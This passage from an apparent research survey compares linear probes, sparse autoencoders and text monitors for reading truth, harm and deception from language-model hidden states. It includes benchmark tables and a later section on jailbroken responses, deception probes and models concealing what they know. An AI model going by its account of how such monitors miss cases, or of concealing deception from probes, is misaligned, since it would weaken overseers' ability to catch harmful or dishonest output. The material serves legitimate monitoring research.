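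| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Difference-in-means, corrected for correlations between features | Yes | The correlations change on new data |
| Logistic regression | Highest probability for the training labels | Yes | Accidental features predict the training labels |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Opposite and confident scores for two contradictory answers | Sign only | Another feature also separates the two answers |

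Difference-in-means is a limiting case of logistic regression. Suppose a ridge penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ is added to the average log loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predicted probabilities approach $\bar y$, the share of positive examples. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

$$w \approx \frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{2\lambda}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

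where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average hidden states of the two classes. The factor in front doesn't affect the ranking, so a heavily penalised logistic regression has the same AUROC as difference-in-means. A study that finds a gap between the two may therefore be measuring its choice of penalty.

LDA uses the class means and the covariance matrix within each class, $\Sigma$. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the class means differ by 1 in the first entry and are equal in the second. Within each class, both entries are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Difference-in-means uses only the first entry, while LDA subtracts 0.9 times the second entry from the first, which cancels most of the noise they share.

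| Correlation in the test data | AUROC of difference-in-means | AUROC of LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| −0.9 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

LDA fits the training data more closely, and it does much better on familiar data but worse when the correlation reverses. Both methods have labels here, unlike in the earlier two-dimensional example with truth and length, where PCA failed because it had none.

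CCS replaces labels with a logical constraint. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They complete each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and normalise the hidden states of each group separately so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't dominate. A linear probe then assigns probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two completions, and training minimises

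$$\sum_i \big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min(p_i^+,\,p_i^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is zero if the two probabilities sum to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every completion a probability of 0.5. It also makes the probe overconfident, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, regardless of the model's own uncertainty.

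*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports that Burns and colleagues often reached more than 80% accuracy with contrast-consistent search (CCS). Accuracy was just 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model they tested that is decoder-only, like GPT and Llama. The consistency constraint may also matter less than it seems. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA on the differences within each pair is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS.

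### Concept detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of detecting 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in text. It used hidden states from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and the Gemma model under test wrote ordinary responses as negatives. The test set also contained harder negatives, where a related word appears in a different sense.

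The table gives the average AUROC over all concepts, then the lowest and highest averages among the four combinations of model and layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained without labels, that splits hidden states into thousands of features.

| Method | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 |
| Linear probe, logistic loss | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 |
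| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.869–0.966 |
| Prompting a language model to rate the text | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.854–0.950 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 |
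| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | 0.375–0.508 |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 | 0.193–0.330 |

The differences among the top three are not statistically significant. LAT does better than chance but trails difference-in-means by 0.23. LAT and PCA also got substantially worse on F1 when Wu and colleagues made positive examples rare, at about 1% of the test set. F1 is a score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

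The two rows for sparse autoencoders show how much labels can contribute without fitting a new direction. Using the training labels to choose among existing features raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917. (*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's verdict on sparse autoencoders, but for steering rather than detection.)

The benchmark tests LAT's mathematics without the template that asks the model about the concept. Wu and colleagues instead paired the hidden states of random tokens from the training texts. Two random tokens differ in word, position and topic, and many such differences affect the hidden states more than the concept does. A low score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show how well LAT works with its template.

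Word counts alone reached 0.914, 0.028 below the best method, so most of the task requires little more than vocabulary. Methods trained on labels can learn these vocabulary differences, but PCA won't necessarily find them. The labels also describe the text rather than what the model will do.

### Finding the most prominent feature

Farquhar and colleagues argue that unsupervised methods have a more basic problem than low accuracy. These methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, which may not represent the model's knowledge.

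Their argument about CCS begins with a short proof. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question $q$, such as whether it contains the letter "z". Define a probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1-h(q)$. The two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe has the best possible loss, and its prediction for every question is $h(q)$. A second theorem, which uses a symmetrical version of the loss function, shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that makes arbitrary predictions with the same loss.

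These theorems don't show whether a linear probe can represent such features or whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained a review, asked for its sentiment and ended with "positive" or "negative". CCS, PCA and a clustering method all recovered the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and clustering instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did CCS from many of its random starting points.

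Both completions of a review contained the same added word. If the word had shifted both hidden states equally, subtracting one from the other would have removed its effect. The effect remained, so the word must also have changed the difference between the "positive" and "negative" states. Pairing therefore protects less against irrelevant features than one might expect.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character named Alice, who was randomly assigned to call the review positive or negative. The unsupervised methods learned her opinion instead of the sentiment. This follows from the design of the pairs, because exactly one of the two completions agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is correct. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times for a similarly clear result. In a third experiment,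 the prompt described Alice's general views without giving her answer to the question. Nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the affected topic.

The hidden states still contained information about sentiment. In a plot of the first three principal components, they formed two main groups by Alice's opinion, with smaller groups by sentiment inside them. A supervised method could learn from labels which grouping to use, unless the two features always agree in the training data. Supervised methods can therefore fail in a similar way.

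### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found such a failure with simple negations. They trained probes on true and false statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, using hidden states from LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They tested the probes on a topic left out of training, first with ordinary statements and then with negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range over three layers.

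| Test topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

On negated statements, five of the six probes did worse than chance. A probe that ignored the negation would get roughly 18% of the negated facts right, because all its correct answers would become wrong. The observed accuracies of 37% to 41% suggest that the probes responded partly to associations like the one between the earth, orbiting and the sun, and partly to something else.

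The probes in the last column were also trained on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic, which helped only a little. These probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, so the numbers may not apply to difference-in-means or logistic regression.

CCS, trained on pairs of ordinary and negated statements, did no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50% because the researchers choose the probe's sign afterwards. In the last layer, the probe gave ordinary statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect negation, even though normalisation should have removed that difference.

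Some linear probes do handle negation. A researcher who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements in hidden states, reported that truth probes for Llama-2-70B often transferred to negated statements about cities and translations. He was commenting on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post that compares fitting methods. In those two datasets, the model's log-probability of a statement correlates negatively with its truth (−0.63 in one and −0.89 in the other), so a probe that only measured likelihood would have failed. He also found that truth probes transferred better in larger models. Since the model, the probe and the training data all differ from Levinstein and Herrmann's, it isn't clear which of these explains the better result.

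*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) attributes the weaknesses of existing truth probes to three flawed assumptions and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

### From truthful to untruthful answers

A truth probe is most useful where a model's output is wrong, but researchers usually fit it where the output is right. To test whether probes transfer from one case to the other, Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models to judge addition problems as either Alice or Bob. Alice is always right, while Bob believes that the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is. When the prompt names Bob, the model should therefore accept "3 + 29 = 42" and reject "3 + 29 = 32".

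The researchers trained probes on easy problems with Alice's name in the prompt and tested them on hard problems with Bob's. A probe succeeds if it still identifies which sums are actually correct. Two sets of models used one fixed prompt format each, and a third used a mixture of 13. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Name first | Name last | Mixture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
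| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| LDA | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| CCS | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| PCA on answer pairs | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Difference-in-means transferred best in this first version of the paper, which covers a single arithmetic dataset. CCS and PCA read a different token from most of the other methods, so the fairest comparison is with logistic regression on the same answer pairs. The three perform similarly when the prompt format is fixed, but with mixed formats CCS and PCA fall almost to chance, while logistic regression drops only to 0.70.

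In theory, unsupervised methods should have an advantage because they can train on problems nobody can label. Mallen and Belrose tried this by fitting them to all the data, including Bob's hard problems. The average AUROC fell to 0.53 for CCS and 0.57 for PCA.

In middle layers, supervised probes tracked the correct sum, but in later layers they often switched to Bob's answers, presumably because those layers are closer to the output. When CCS and PCA worked at all, they almost never made this switch. On Alice's problems, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a supervised probe can't separate them. Its behaviour on Bob's problems therefore depends on which of the two is easier to read at the chosen layer.

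*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity. If a question has only two options and the model lies, a probe can find the right answer by detecting which option the model gives and picking the other. A probe trained and tested within one condition scored 0.985 this way. Its score dropped to chance when it was trained on honest answers and tested on answers where the model concealed what it knew. Another readout, based on contrasts between more than two options, still worked in the same test.

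### Eight methods across 18 datasets

The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight fitting methods on Llama-2-13b-chat, including LAT, CCS, PCA, difference-in-means, LDA and logistic regression. It fits each method to 18 datasets at ten layers, with 400 training questions, giving about 1,500 probes. The datasets cover a wider range of topics, from film reviews and school science questions to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France".

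The post measures transfer by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. Among probes from the middle and later layers, 36% had an average recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe recovered 92.8%. It was a difference-in-means probe trained on DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts.

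The fitting method mattered less than in AxBench. The post reports that most methods performed similarly, with supervised ones somewhat ahead. LDA was the exception. It did better than difference-in-means on familiar datasets but much worse on new ones, as in the numerical example above. Subtracting the average hidden state of all the answers to a question, which removes features of the question itself, improved PCA significantly.

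Probes transferred better between datasets from the same paper than between datasets from different papers, which suggests that part of each direction reflects a prompt format or question style. Some datasets came from Zou and colleagues' paper and had a suffix about how plausible the answer was. Probes trained on these transferred better than probes trained on most of the simple factual statements, but worse than probes trained on the datasets that Burns and colleagues used.

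Recovered accuracy can make weak probes look good. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is 62% accurate, random guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy. The headline figures are therefore hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies. To check that the probes measured more than likelihood, the post tested them on TruthfulQA, where popular falsehoods have high likelihood. Of the probes that recovered over 80%, 94.6% passed, but many did worse than prompting the model for a calibrated judgement.

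### Zou's defence of LAT

Andy Zou, who led the original RepE paper, has objected to equating LAT with ordinary probing. He argues that linear probes often generalise poorly and are ineffective for controlling a model. He thinks LAT works because researchers carefully choose the task in the prompt and where to read the hidden state, not only because of the linear model.

There is a lot of evidence that supervised probes transfer poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations, and the last-token probes in Sam and colleagues' experiments fell to chance on a new dataset. But comparing supervised probes with PCA requires testing both methods on the same shift in data. In the quirky models and in the forum post, supervised probes transferred at least as well on average as unsupervised ones, so PCA mostly shares this weakness.

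His claim about control holds for logistic regression but not for all supervised directions. Wu and colleagues also used each direction to steer the Gemma models and rated the results from 0 to 2. The linear probe scored 0.098, LAT 0.127 and difference-in-means 0.239, while a simple prompt scored 0.894. If directions that control a model are also more likely to transfer, these scores favour difference-in-means over LAT. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) handles the same trade-off by using difference-in-means to study how a concept affects the output and an LDA-corrected direction to measure accuracy.

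The evidence on task design mostly supports Zou. LAT did badly in AxBench, which left out the template, and accuracy dropped sharply when Zou removed the template in his own experiments. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes a stronger claim about dependence on wording, as its title indicates, using difference-in-means directions on data they weren't fitted to. But a supervised probe can use a good template too, and a template doesn't guarantee success. Farquhar and colleagues asked directly about sentiment in their prompts, and PCA still found the irrelevant word.

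A decisive test would fit every method to the same hidden states at the end of LAT's template and give each the same small number of labels. The comparisons above gave supervised methods 144 to 4,096 labelled examples, whereas Zou and colleagues often used 25 or fewer to choose the sign and layer. With so few labels, each class average is noisy, so PCA might well have the advantage.

### One direction against a full probe

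A study from August 2026 asks whether a single direction can replace a full linear probe. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024 numbers per hidden state, to separate 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions. These were the best results over all layers for the directions and the full probe:

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
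| Difference-in-means | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| Direction of the probe's weights | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| Full logistic-regression probe | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt | 0.960 | 0.99 |
| Prompt length | 0.648 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.488 | 0.48 |

The full linear probe and the projection onto its weight vector must give the same ranking and the same AUROC, because the probe itself uses only that one direction. Their match therefore doesn't support Nabi's interpretation that the distinction is essentially one-dimensional. Comparing the full probe with difference-in-means, which used no optimisation, is more informative, but each made only one error in 400, too few to reveal a difference. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, with a low of about 0.73 in the middle layers, so more than one direction can separate these prompts.

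The random-label control tests whether the fitting procedure produces high scores by itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a standard version, in which researchers shuffle the training labels but leave the hidden states and test labels unchanged. A score near chance then means that the real result depends on the match between labels and hidden states. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that, on a synthetic task, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes trained on the real labels reached 0.9997 or more.

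A probe can pass the shuffled-label control by detecting vocabulary rather than reasoning. In Nabi's study, word frequencies predicted the class almost perfectly, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to vocabulary, so the control gives the same result whether the probe detects reasoning or just numbers and units. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires two controls when the classes come from different sets of texts, random labels and the strongest classifier that uses only surface features of the text.

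Another control keeps the labels and replaces the direction with a random one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions had an average AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The individual AUROCs were also narrowly spread around 0.5, which is evidence that random directions separate the classes poorly. The average would be close to 0.5 even if many of them separated the classes well, because a direction $v$ and its opposite $-v$ are equally likely and their AUROCs sum to 1. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* therefore measures its results against the spread of each control. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also repeats the search for the best layer with shuffled labels, because the best of many chance results is usually above 0.5.

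Nabi also tested whether directions change with further training, by comparing the base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. New directions fitted to the trained model still had an AUROC of 1.00, but their average cosine similarity with the old ones was only 0.45, and it fell to 0.17 in some middle layers. A probe may need refitting after every round of training. But cosine similarity alone doesn't show how badly an old direction would perform. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value, so 0.45 is still a strong overlap, and the old direction might still separate prompts as different as these.

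## Predicting harmful, deceptive and future behaviour

Researchers predicting harm or deception usually compare a hidden-state probe with a second model that reads the text. Guan and colleagues found that specialised text monitors detected harmful responses slightly better than probes did, but added several hundred thousand times as much computation. Such comparisons rarely include the responding model's own output probabilities. The main exception is OpenAI's work on prompted probing, in which researchers ask the model about a text before reading its hidden states.

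### Harmful responses

Guan and colleagues collected 918 responses that Qwen2.5-32B wrote to harmful requests. Of these responses, 384 were harmful and 534 were safe. The requests used two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One casts the model as a fictional character, and the other pressures it not to refuse.

The probes read hidden states from layer 48 and used the four pooling rules (mean, last token, rolling and attention). The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 labelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe responses. Testing them on jailbroken responses therefore also tests transfer to a new kind of prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same examples as one of the two text monitors. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety model with 4 billion parameters.

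The researchers set thresholds intended to flag 1% or 5% of safe responses. The table gives the share of harmful responses each monitor caught on the test set, followed by its actual false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught / false alarms, 1% target | Caught / false alarms, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 95.4% / 10.4% |
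| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 96.8% / 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% |

The best probe ranks 1.8% of harmful–safe pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3Guard. The difference in AUROC (0.014) is larger than its 95% margin of error, which is about 0.011 by the Hanley–McNeil approximation if the 829 test responses are independent. The probes had the same labels as the fine-tuned monitor, so extra labels can't explain its lead. But fine-tuning adapted the monitor's internal computation to the task, whereas a probe can only reweight what the 32-billion-parameter model already computes.

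### Why the false-alarm targets failed

The mean probe's threshold was meant to allow 1% false alarms, but it flagged 19 of 483 safe test responses (3.9%). The researchers had set it on a calibration sample with only 51 safe responses. One false alarm among 51 is already 2.0%, so the threshold had to flag none of them, and the highest-scoring safe response in effect determined where it was set.

A new safe response from the same population has a 1 in 52 chance (1.9%) of scoring higher than all 51. This is only an average, and an unlucky sample gives a much worse threshold. The probability that the true false-alarm rate is at least $f$ is

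$$(1-f)^{51}$$

which is about 0.13 for $f = 0.039$. A rate of 3.9% is therefore unsurprising even if nothing changed between calibration and testing.

The 19.0% at the 5% target is harder to explain by chance. If the 51 safe responses were independent, a threshold that flags two or three of them would have a true rate that high less than 1% of the time. Some responses share a prompt and probably get similar scores, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. But the text monitors used the same calibration responses and came much closer to the target.

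These errors also make the detection rates hard to compare. At the 5% target, the mean probe caught more harmful responses than Qwen3Guard, but its false alarm rate was more than three times as high.

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the test rates at the 1% target still apply. The mean probe would flag about 90 harmful responses and 386 safe ones. Qwen3Guard would flag about 95 harmful and 208 safe responses, and the fine-tuned monitor about 93 harmful and 20 safe, although the figure of 20 is extrapolated from a single false alarm in the test.

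*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a high AUROC doesn't establish that an alarm is reliable. In one case it cites, a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 was not necessarily identifying malicious content. In another, acting on the scores of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful.

### Detection while the model writes

A monitor can prevent more harm if it raises the alarm before the response is complete. Guan and colleagues scored the unfinished text every 32 characters and recorded the first score above the threshold. A safe response counted as a false alarm if any of its scores crossed the threshold, so longer responses had more chances to cause one. With 30 independent checks and a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, 26% of safe responses would trigger an alarm. The researchers therefore calibrated the threshold on the highest score that each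 safe response reached.

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

Qwen3Guard caught about 12 more of the 346 harmful responses than the rolling probe, but it also flagged ten of the 172 safe ones, compared with the probe's three. A lower threshold for the probe would have increased both its catches and its false alarms. Since these thresholds came from only 28 safe responses, the results don't show which monitor would catch more at the same rate of false alarms.

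In a response of 1,000 characters, Qwen3Guard's median first alarm would come at about the 34th character and the rolling probe's at about the 143rd. Guan and colleagues warn that an early alarm may not come before the harmful content, and that it may be a reaction to the request. When they repeated the test on responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fine-tuned text monitor flagged 61.7% of the harmful cases before the response had begun, and 26.4% of the safe ones.

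The fine-tuned monitor had an AUROC of 0.995 on complete responses but did worst on unfinished ones. This may be partly because it was trained only on complete responses, but so were the probes. Qwen3Guard-Stream is the only one of the six designed to score partial text.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the safety training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Replacing every response that the rolling probe flagged with a refusal then cut the jailbreak success rate from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Blocking doesn't require access to hidden states, because text monitors also worked in a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where Qwen3Guard left the fewest harmful responses at the 5% target.

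### The marginal cost of a probe

A probe on the responding model needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the hidden states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for detecting misuse with little computation. Guan and colleagues estimated the extra arithmetic for an average conversation of about 440 tokens. In their formulas, $H$ is the length of a hidden state (5,120 for this model), $L$ is the number of tokens and $P$ is the number of parameters in a text monitor.

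| Monitor | Formula | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | $2H$ | 10 thousand |
| Mean probe | $LH + 2H$ | 2.3 million |
| Rolling probe | $2LH + 2L$ | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | $4LH + 5L$ | 9.1 million |
| Qwen3Guard | $2PL$ | 3.4 trillion |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | $2PL$ | 7.0 trillion |

Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as many operations as the rolling probe. But by the same formula, the 32-billion-parameter model itself uses about 28 trillion operations to process 442 tokens, so Qwen3Guard adds about 12%. A probe would save nearly all of that 12%, which matters to a company that serves many users but may be unimportant to a researcher checking a few thousand responses.

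The probe saves compute only if it runs on the model that generates the response. To score another model's text, the 32-billion-parameter model has to process all of it, which takes about eight times as much compute as Qwen3Guard.

These estimates also leave out the resources needed to build and maintain the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a hidden-state monitor is tied to one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), and that researchers usually test a monitor only on the checkpoint it was built for. A text monitor can still be used after an update, although it may become less accurate if the style of the responses changes.

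Scores based on the responding model's own output, such as the log-probability of the response or its token entropy, would need almost as little compute as a probe. Saving compute is therefore a reason to use a probe instead of a second model, but not a reason to use hidden states instead of logits.

### The responding model's own judgement

Guan and colleagues didn't include a baseline made from the 32-billion-parameter model's logits. The fine-tuned text monitor computes its score by comparing the logits of a "safe" and an "unsafe" label, but those logits come from a different model that reads the finished text. The experiment therefore can't show whether hidden states predict harm better than the responding model's own logits do.

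The log-probability of a response may be a poor signal of harm, because a jailbroken model might assign high probability to harmful instructions. A stronger baseline would be to ask the model whether the response is harmful and compare the logits for "yes" and "no". Training a probe on the full logits, with the same 20,000 examples and the same tokens as the representation probe, would separate the effect of the probe's input from the effect of training on labels.

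The tests on other models' responses suggest that the probes mostly detect harmful text. The rolling probe did almost as well on responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the large model had only read, as on the large model's own. The signal therefore doesn't require the large model to intend harm, and the model and its probe together act as another text monitor. On responses from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rolling probe's AUROC fell to 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned monitor and 0.916 for Qwen3Guard.

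Probes sometimes outperform text monitors. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a preliminary test on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless conversations, in which hidden-state probes did better than three general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini) and two smaller safety models. General-purpose models may be weaker monitors than a specialised one, and a probe trained on examples similar to the test set has a further advantage over a model that only follows instructions.

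### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared predictions from hidden states with predictions from logits, using the same model and question for both. They gave a version of GPT-4o a passage and asked a question about it, such as whether it contained violence, to be answered "Yes" or "No". For the hidden-state prediction, they used a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of this prompt. The method resembles LAT but uses a supervised probe instead of principal component analysis.

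They tested it on harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, on the sentiment of film reviews, and on GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for it. Only the last task is about the model's own behaviour. They took the hidden states from a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, which worked best.

The logit baseline was the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit after a similar prompt. It needs no training and did well, especially compared with probes trained on few labels. Both prompted and ordinary probes could beat it when trained on enough labels. The probes' advantage was largest on SimpleQA, where every type of probe substantially outperformed the baseline.

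Part of that advantage may come from recognising difficult questions. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong, so the label depends entirely on the question. No question appeared in both training and test data, but a probe could still learn which topics GPT-4o tends to get wrong. The logit difference is not trained on labelled examples, so a fairer comparison would include classifiers trained on the question text and on the full logits.

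The comparison between LAT and the logit difference gives both methods similar help, since LAT uses labels only to choose the sign of its direction. LAT did about as well as prompted probing when labels were scarce, but it never outperformed the logit difference. Applying PCA only to differences between examples of opposite classes hardly improved LAT. Zou and colleagues found the reverse on TruthfulQA, where LAT usually beat the model's verbal judgement. Tillman and Mossing suggest that GPT-4o may be better at judging text than the Llama 2 models in the earlier work.

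They also trained a second classifier on the probe's score together with the logit difference. For harassment and violence, it did no better than the better of the two alone. This suggests that at least one of the two sources, hidden states or logits, contained little information that the other lacked.

Prompted probes needed fewer labels than ordinary last-token probes and transferred at least as well, including from English to other languages. But they lose much of the computational advantage, because the model has to process the text again with a question attached. Placing the question after the text reduces the extra computation when there are several questions, because the model can process the text once and reuse the result. For a 1,000-token conversation and ten 30-token questions, this means processing 1,300 tokens instead of 10,300.

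Tillman and Mossing did little to improve the wording of their questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, so better prompting might raise the logit baseline. They also observed informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence, which is consistent with Guan and colleagues' result for specialised text monitors.

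### Deception

Hidden states should have the clearest advantage over text in detecting deception. A deceptive reply can look exactly like an honest one, and a monitor reading the text without knowing the facts has little other evidence.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, as the original RepE paper did to find its honesty direction. According to Tillman and Mossing, these probes detected deceptive behaviour well and often outperformed black-box methods. One version added a follow-up question and read the hidden states at that question, much like prompted probing. As in OpenAI's experiments, unsupervised directions did worse than supervised ones.

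A probe that beats a text-only method may still not beat output probabilities, and Tillman and Mossing mention no logit baseline in their summary. The log-probability of the reply is unlikely to help detect a lie, because a model may give a false denial the same high probability, such as 0.99, as a true answer.

The more informative baseline is again a follow-up question. A model asked whether its reply was honest might always say "yes", but with lower log-odds after deceptive replies. A probe at that position might then have no advantage over the log-odds alone. If the log-odds are the same after honest and deceptive replies and the probe still distinguishes them, the hidden state contains information that the log-odds lack. Anyone who has already run the follow-up question could easily make this comparison.

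The result would also depend on whether the model has a reason to hide its deception. Tillman and Mossing note that the follow-up probes worked when a model was asked to admit its own misalignment, but that nobody had tested them on a model under strong pressure to conceal it. An ordinary probe doesn't ask the model a question that could alert it.

### Before the first word

A prediction made at the end of the prompt could stop a harmful or incorrect response before any of it exists. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on hidden states from the prompt to predict six properties of the coming response:

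- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its view of a factual claim would match the truth

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, tested on eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the actual values for chat models and less strongly for base models. On the other four properties, the probes did better than random guessing. Accuracy was lower on new datasets but stayed above the baseline. Larger models within a family were more predictable, at least for length and choice of animal.

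Dong and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models plan their responses. But they generated each response by always choosing the most likely next token, so the prompt determined the whole response. Any property of the response could then, in principle, be predicted from the prompt, whether or not the model plans ahead. For example, "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer reply than a request for a date, and a classifier that only counts words in the prompt might predict that difference.

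The study compares the probes with random guessing and, for length, with the model's own estimate. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length, and chat models' estimates correlated only slightly better. Consistent over- or underestimation can't explain this, because the researchers used a rank correlation. However, the probes were trained on thousands of known lengths.

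There was no logit or log-probability baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the obvious one is to ask for the answer immediately and read the probabilities of the options. If the most likely letter usually matches the model's choice after its explanation, the output already reveals the choice. For the other properties, a full-logit probe could use the distribution over the first word of the response. The researchers chose properties that the first word alone doesn't determine, but the scores of all the alternatives contain much more information than the chosen word. (Song and colleagues' study of agents' habits has the opposite gap, as it tested log-probabilities but no hidden states.)

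Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it did so. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also worked on other factual datasets and outperformed both black-box baselines and the confidence that the models stated in words. Stated confidence is a weaker baseline than the probability of "yes", but Sam and colleagues found that even this probability was barely better than chance before the model had answered a free-form question. The probes might therefore outperform it too.

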